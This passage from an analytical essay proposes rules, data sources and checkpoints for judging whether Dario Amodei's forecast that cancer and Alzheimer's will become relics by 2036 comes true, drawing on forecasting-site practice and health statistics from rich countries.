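All of these figures vary by place. Hepatitis C deaths in the United States have fallen fast enough to meet the official target for 2024, while the world is far behind its own target. Between 2015 and 2024, the number of infected people fell by 34 per cent in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, which includes Egypt, but by only 2 per cent in its African region.

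The gap is at least as wide for cancer. WHO has reported that comprehensive cancer treatment is available in more than 90 per cent of high-income countries but fewer than 15 per cent of low-income ones. Doctors cure more than 80 per cent of children with cancer in rich countries, and fewer than 30 per cent in many poorer ones. According to WHO figures from 2024, one woman in 12 in the most developed countries will be diagnosed with breast cancer in her lifetime and one in 71 will die of it, or about one death for every six diagnoses. In the least developed countries, one in 27 will be diagnosed and one in 48 will die, which is more than one death for every two diagnoses.

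About 6 per cent of the world's cancer deaths occur in the United States and about 34 per cent in all high-income countries together, so even if cancer became rare in every high-income country, most of the world's cancer deaths could continue.

| Where cancer deaths fall | Fall in world cancer deaths |
|---|---|
| By 95% in the United States only | 6% |
| By 95% in all high-income countries only | 32% |
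| By 95% in high-income countries and half as much elsewhere | 64% |
| By 95% everywhere | 95% |

The third row is a rough version of Amodei's guess that about half of the benefits would reach even the poorest countries. Middle-income countries would presumably do better than the poorest, so the total could be higher than 64 per cent. His forecast would probably still fail if judged worldwide, even if everything went as he expects.

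There is still a good case for judging the forecast by worldwide results. Amodei's sentence about relics had no geographical limit, and most people who die of cancer live outside rich countries. He also wrote that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI improved health and living standards in rich countries while doing little for poor ones. But he expected poorer countries to lag behind at first, so a worldwide test would hold him to more than he predicted. It would also rest on weak data, because most countries lack good figures for new cancer cases.

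Using the United States alone would be simpler. Its death records are good, new drugs often arrive there first, and Anthropic was selling its shares on an American exchange. But the result would depend heavily on one country's insurance system, which has left many hepatitis C patients untreated. Letting each side pick its own country would be worse, because a disease will probably have declined unusually fast in at least one small country among the dozens of rich ones.

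Rich countries taken together are the fairest place to test the forecast. They have the money and hospitals to use a new treatment quickly, so if cancer and Alzheimer's were still common there in 2036, it would be hard to blame poverty. Testing it there also fits the comparison with scurvy and plague, which people in rich countries think of as relics although both still occur elsewhere. A verdict on this basis should include the words "in rich countries", because a disease that had become rare in Denmark and Japan could still be killing millions in India and Nigeria.

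## Draft rules for grading the forecast, and a timetable for tracking it

Testing Amodei's forecast in rich countries still requires a measure, a threshold, a data source and a date. Forecasting websites have methods for setting these details in advance, and some already have questions about curing cancer or Alzheimer's. None of those questions matches what Amodei said, so a fair test needs new rules.

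### How forecasting websites settle questions

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, members estimate how likely an event is, and staff later decide whether it happened. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which a question passes if a clairvoyant could say for certain whether the event had happened. "Will cancer be a relic of the past by 2036?" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know what counts as a relic. The usual remedy is to ask several narrower questions. For example, an author could ask whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies, instead of whether it will decline as a world power.

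A narrow question needs a threshold, a deadline and a named source, but grading can still go wrong with all three. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the question resolved as No because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. In another case, two people bet in 2016 on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. Near the deadline, they needed an arbiter because it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" meant.

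When a source stops publishing, Metaculus lets its staff replace it with an equivalent one, but they can't always find one. Metaculus' *FAQ* gives the example of a question that relied on a yearly Microsoft report for the price of ransomware kits. Microsoft left the figure out, nobody found a substitute, and staff settled the question as Ambiguous, meaning that nobody could establish the facts. They use a different verdict, Annulled, when the facts are clear but the question was badly written, such as one that asked when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" without choosing among the definitions that physicists use.

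A question about Alzheimer's could fail in either of these ways. The survey that would settle it may not get funded, or specialists may disagree about who has the disease even if the survey is done. Metaculus also requires that a question have a clear way to resolve No as well as Yes. If a question can only resolve Yes or be cancelled, forecasters learn to raise their estimates.

*Systematizing Epistemics* explains that rules can either specify every detail in advance or state general principles and a procedure for deciding later. A forecast with ten years to run needs both. Graders should fix the thresholds now, before anyone knows whom they will favour, and use the principles and procedure for changes in medicine that they cannot foresee.

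### Existing forecasts about cures

Manifold is a website where people bet, mostly with play money, on questions that anyone can write. One question, *Will we get a cure for cancer before 2037?*, has almost the same deadline as Amodei's forecast. The answer is Yes if, in at least four of nine named countries, 95 per cent of people diagnosed with cancer are alive and in complete remission 18 months later. In April 2025, bettors put the chance of Yes at 17 per cent on a version with an earlier deadline, *Will we get a cure for cancer before 2032?*

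That threshold is too strict because many cancer patients are old, and perhaps 3 or 4 per cent would die of something else within 18 months even if cancer killed nobody. That leaves almost no room for patients whose cancer persists. The threshold is also too lenient, because a treatment that put everyone into remission for two years and cured nobody would meet it. The 17 per cent deserves little weight because only about 18 people had bet, and traders gain little by tying up money for years to correct a price that is too high.

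Metaculus has drawn more forecasters. In November 2025, the middle estimate of 93 people answering its question *When will the average survival rate of all cancers exceed 75%?* (2018) was September 2030. Four months earlier, it had been August 2029. If the question refers to five-year relative survival in the United States, even the later date looks optimistic. That rate took about four decades to rise from 49 to 70 per cent, or about half a point a year. At that pace, another five points would take about ten years.

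Another question, Metaculus' *Will cancer mortality ↓ by 50% by 2051?*, is paired with one about the approval of a cell therapy made from donors' cells. In December 2024 the community's estimate was 80 per cent. That was high given existing trends, but it was for a much smaller fall than the one in Amodei's essay, and it allowed 15 more years.

In the Alzheimer's questions, a few words can change how well a drug must work. In December 2025, Manifold traders put the chance at 57 per cent that by 2035 the FDA will approve a drug that slows the disease's yearly progression by at least 50 per cent "compared to the standard of care". One trader asked whether the standard of care meant older drugs that only ease symptoms, or the amyloid antibodies, which already slow decline by about 30 per cent. If it means the antibodies, the new drug must halve the remaining 70 per cent of the decline, which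 means slowing the disease by about 65 per cent compared with no antibody treatment.

Manifold's *Will Alzheimer's be cured by 2040?* requires a treatment that works in at least 75 per cent of cases, across all forms of the disease. Its author added those conditions only after someone asked what would count as a cure. Manifold's *When will Alzheimers be cured* requires a cure that works at every stage but "does not have to be widely available". In November 2025, when about ten people had taken part, its expected date was 2041.

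The most careful survey covers drugs discovered by AI rather than cures. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly questions a group of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about drugs that the FDA approved in a given year or the year before: what percentage of their sales will come from drugs that AI discovered? To settle the answer, staff check FDA records and the companies' own accounts. If they cannot decide, at least five outside experts vote.

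In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median estimate among 277 experts was that AI-discovered drugs would account for 1.6 per cent of sales in 2027, 5 per cent in 2030 and 25 per cent in 2040. A group of people with strong forecasting records expected 45 per cent in 2040. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports that no AI-discovered drug had won FDA approval by July 2026, so the share starts at zero. Sales are a poor guide to Amodei's forecast, though, because one popular weight-loss drug could account for most of them without curing any disease on his list.

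LEAP's questions in June and July 2026 covered health more directly, but not cancer or Alzheimer's. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall by about 80 per cent between 2023 and 2050. Many panellists blamed those deaths on poverty and weak health systems, so the estimate is less informative about rich countries. Still, these experts expect a smaller fall over 27 years than Amodei's essay suggested for cancer.

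### Three proposed rules

Neither Amodei nor any forecasting website has agreed to the three rules proposed below. All three use data from the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Australia, the Netherlands and Sweden. These countries have more than 700 million people combined, good death records, and cancer registries that cover nearly everyone. Graders should pool the countries' figures and standardise every rate to their combined age mix in 2025. Americans make up almost half of the combined population, so the forecast cannot pass if the United States fails badly.

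| | Literal | Essay-based | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | New cases and deaths each below 4 per 100,000 people a year | New cases and deaths each down at least 95% | New treatments and preventives could together prevent at least half of cancer deaths |
| Alzheimer's dementia | New cases below 4 per 100,000 a year, and fewer than 40 per 100,000 living with it | New cases down at least 90% | New preventives could prevent at least half of new cases, or a treatment restores daily abilities in most patients |
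| Baseline | None needed | 2025 | Cases and deaths in 2025, counting only products approved after August 2026 |
| Test date | Calendar year 2036 | Calendar year 2036 | Approval before 10 November 2036 |
| Population | All eight countries, pooled | All eight countries, pooled | Ordinary patients can get the product in at least four of the eight |
| Data source | Death records, cancer registries, dementia surveys | Death records, cancer registries, dementia surveys | Randomised trials and regulators' records |
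| Verdict by | End of 2040 | End of 2040 | End of 2039 |

2036 is a fairer test year than 2035, the last full calendar year before the deadline. Only seven weeks of 2036 fall after the 10 November deadline, and a disease in steep decline could change a great deal in the ten months before it. Using 2036 gives Amodei a small advantage and slightly lowers the required decline in cancer deaths, to 24 per cent a year, counting from 2025.

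The literal rule uses WHO's elimination threshold for cervical cancer. If applied to all cancers combined, that threshold would allow about 14,000 new cases a year in the United States, compared with more than two million now. The rule would also allow about 136,000 Americans to be living with Alzheimer's dementia, compared with 7.4 million today. Prevention alone could not reduce the number that far by 2036, so meeting the rule would also require a cure.

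The essay-based rule uses Amodei's own cancer figures. He gave none for Alzheimer's. For that disease, 90 per cent is a better threshold than 95 because some people with other dementias will wrongly test positive, so surveys would still find cases even if Alzheimer's had vanished. The rule excludes people who already had Alzheimer's dementia because Amodei warned in the essay that existing damage might be hard to reverse.

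Under a lenient rule that required only "cures for most cancer patients", the forecast might pass today, because five-year relative survival in the United States is already 70 per cent. The proposed rule is therefore based on the deaths that still occur. It uses the weighted score for approvals from an earlier section, which is based on deaths for cancer and new cases for Alzheimer's. A preventive treatment that suited 80 per cent of the people at risk and prevented 70 per cent of their cases would score 56 per cent and pass.

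Companies would have to win approval by the deadline, but graders could use trial results up to the end of 2039 to check that the benefit lasted. A pass would show that Amodei was largely right about the science, but not that either disease had become a relic.

The essay-based rule is the best choice for a single verdict, because Amodei chose its cancer threshold himself. The other two rules would show whether a failure was narrow or complete.

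Some foreseeable problems need rules of their own:

- If doctors stop calling some tumours cancer, graders keep counting them under the 2025 definitions.
- A new case of Alzheimer's dementia needs both symptoms and a positive biomarker, with the same test and cut-off in both periods.
- Total dementia at each age must also fall by at least half. About 60 per cent of people with dementia test positive for Alzheimer's, so a real 90 per cent fall in Alzheimer's would lower the total by about 54 per cent.
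- If nobody carries out suitable dementia surveys, graders look at new diagnoses of any dementia in national health records. If these have not fallen at all, the forecast fails for Alzheimer's. If they have fallen, the result is Ambiguous.
- If war or a pandemic pushes life expectancy below its 2025 level, graders annul any pass, because people may have died before they could develop either disease.

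Five specialists, chosen by the end of 2028 and independent of Anthropic, should settle anything else by majority vote.

### Both diseases, the role of AI, and late arrival

Amodei said of both diseases that "these will be relics", so the forecast is correct only if both cancer and Alzheimer's pass. If each had a 30 per cent chance of passing and the outcomes were unrelated, the chance of both passing would be 9 per cent. The outcomes are probably related, since the same advances in AI could help with both, but the chance of both passing still could not exceed 30 per cent. Graders should also publish a verdict for each disease, because success against cancer alone would be a historic achievement.

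The forecast can count as correct even if AI is not what ends the diseases. In the passage that Reece transcribed, Amodei predicted what would happen to the diseases but not what would cause it. If a vaccine developed without AI ended Alzheimer's in 2034, his prediction about Alzheimer's would be right, though his reason for it might be wrong.

Whether AI deserves the credit is a separate question, and existing rules differ. Manifold's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA* excludes a drug if AI identified the target but did not help design the molecule. Murphy and colleagues accept any significant use of AI in discovering a drug, which might cover nearly every new drug by 2036. Their question about famous mathematical problems uses a better test, which requires a majority of five specialists to agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and "likely could not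 have been produced without the AI."

Oncologists and dementia researchers could apply that test to whichever treatments caused most of the decline. They should first subtract the decline expected from the old trend. If cancer mortality continued to fall by 1.5 per cent a year, it would be about 15 per cent lower in 2036 than in 2025, even without AI.

If the forecast fails, it should count as a miss even if powerful AI arrived late, because in the video Amodei did not make the forecast conditional on when powerful AI arrives. Critics and supporters can still test the essay's argument separately with what Metaculus calls a conditional pair. Forecasters estimate the chance of success if powerful AI arrives by 2030, and the chance if it does not. Once it is clear which condition came true, Metaculus scores that estimate and annuls the other.

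Somebody would have to judge whether powerful AI had arrived. LEAP plans to ask its panel in December 2030 whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid, and a majority for "rapid" could serve as a rough substitute for that judgement. Even this test would need careful wording. LEAP's first report gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, but LEAP had asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid". *Introducing LEAP* reports that LEAP corrected the report after readers objected.

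Partial success should not count as a pass, but graders should publish how far each disease has declined next to the verdict. If cancer mortality fell by 60 per cent, a verdict of "wrong" would be accurate but would leave out the most important fact. A points system would cause more arguments than it settled, because Amodei gave no probability and nobody can tell from "I think" how confident he was.

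Graders also should not declare the forecast correct early. Manifold's *Will David Schneider-Joseph's bet about Beta Amyloids and Alzheimer's end up true* concerns a 12-year bet about amyloid that stays open until the end, whatever happens in between. The same rule suits Amodei's forecast, since a drug that looks like a cure in 2031 may not look like one in 2035.

### When the figures for 2036 will exist

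| Data | Usual delay | Figures for 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths | About 11 months | Late 2037 |
| Deaths in the other seven countries | One to two years | 2038 |
| US cancer registries | About 28 months | April 2039 |
| Cancer registries in the other seven countries | Two to four years | 2038 to 2040 |
| World cancer estimates | About two years | 2038 |
| Dementia surveys | Three to six years after the examinations | 2040 or later |

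The first count from US cancer registries is usually a little too low, and late reports raise it over the following years. These revisions would affect the grade only if the fall were very close to 95 per cent.

The world estimates will arrive sooner than some national figures, but they will be based partly on older data. The International Agency for Research on Cancer also publishes actual registry counts from around the world, but these take much longer to appear. Its volume on cancers diagnosed from 2013 to 2017 came out in 2023. At that pace, counts that include 2036 would come out in about 2043.

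Dementia surveys are the weakest part of the timetable. Researchers examined a representative sample of older Americans in 2016 and 2017 but didn't publish the national estimate until 2022. To measure new cases in 2036, they would have to examine the same people in 2035 and 2037, then publish within three years. They would also need a baseline from around 2025, so someone has to pay for the first examinations soon.

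A failure could become clear sooner than a success. The essay-based rule requires both cancer measures to fall by 95 per cent, so if deaths had fallen by only 30 per cent, it would be clear by 2038 that the cancer forecast had failed. Confirming a success would also require registry data, so it could not happen before about 2040.

### Checkpoints from 2028 to 2036

The table works backwards from the essay-based rule. Its thresholds are judgements, and a result between the two columns would be inconclusive. It uses American figures for cancer because they are published early.

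| End of | Indicator | Keeps the forecast alive | Counts strongly against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Donanemab in people without symptoms | Cuts the risk of impairment by at least half | No benefit |
| 2028 | New drugs for advanced cancer | Early trials put most patients into lasting remission in several common cancers | No drug in human trials shows anything similar |
| 2030 | Best Alzheimer's prevention trial | Prevents at least 90% of cases over two years | Prevents 50% or less |
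| 2030 | Weighted score of new cancer treatments in phase 3 | 20% or more | Below 5% |
| 2032 | The same score | 50% or more | Below 20% |
| 2032 | Cancer prevention | A trial prevents most new cancers within a few years | No such method has reached phase 3 |
| 2032 | Alzheimer's prevention | Approved, with mass testing under way | Nothing close to approval |
| 2034 | US cancer death rate for 2033 | Down at least 50% from 2025 | Down less than 20% |
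| 2034 | New cancer patients receiving the new treatments | More than 80% | Less than 40% |
| 2036 | US cancer death rate for 2035 | Down at least 90% | Down less than 50% |
| 2036 | US cancer diagnoses for 2033 | Down at least 50% | Down less than 10% |
| 2036 | New dementia diagnoses in health records | Down at least half at each age | No fall |

The readings for 2028 are the least decisive. If donanemab fails because amyloid is the wrong target, a drug aimed at something else could still succeed. The cancer reading is not final either, because the fastest drugs could enter human trials several years after 2028 and still arrive in time.

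The table omits death rates until 2034 because an ordinary figure in 2030 would prove little. Amodei expects progress to accelerate, so his supporters could reasonably reply that the new treatments had not arrived yet. That reply would be much weaker by the end of 2036. If the death rate for 2035 were only half its 2025 level, it would have to fall by another 90 per cent in a single year to meet the forecast.

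Cancer prevention is the hardest 2032 checkpoint to meet, because the forecast requires a way to stop or remove early growths in people who already have them.

Other indicators could give false hope. The first approval of an AI-designed drug will make headlines, but one drug for a rare disease would change almost nothing. Counts of drugs in trials can also mislead. Insilico's list showed rentosertib twice because it was in two studies at once, so Good Judgment Open, another forecasting website, told forecasters to count it once.

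Small early trials are riskier still, because their results can be both impressive and wrong. In a Manifold comment on the amyloid bet, a supporter of the amyloid theory calculated from early trontinemab data that scores on a short memory and thinking test had declined 65 per cent more slowly on the drug than on placebo. The commenter added that the error bars were wide and that results from the larger trials could be quite a bit worse or better.

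Rising five-year survival, falling amyloid and fewer recorded cases of Alzheimer's could also raise hopes without any real progress, as earlier sections explained.

A rise in diagnoses can also be misleading. Blood tests for many cancers could increase diagnoses even while saving lives, and the mass testing that would follow a successful drug to prevent Alzheimer's could do the same. The last row of the table therefore counts only dementia, not positive tests in people who are well.
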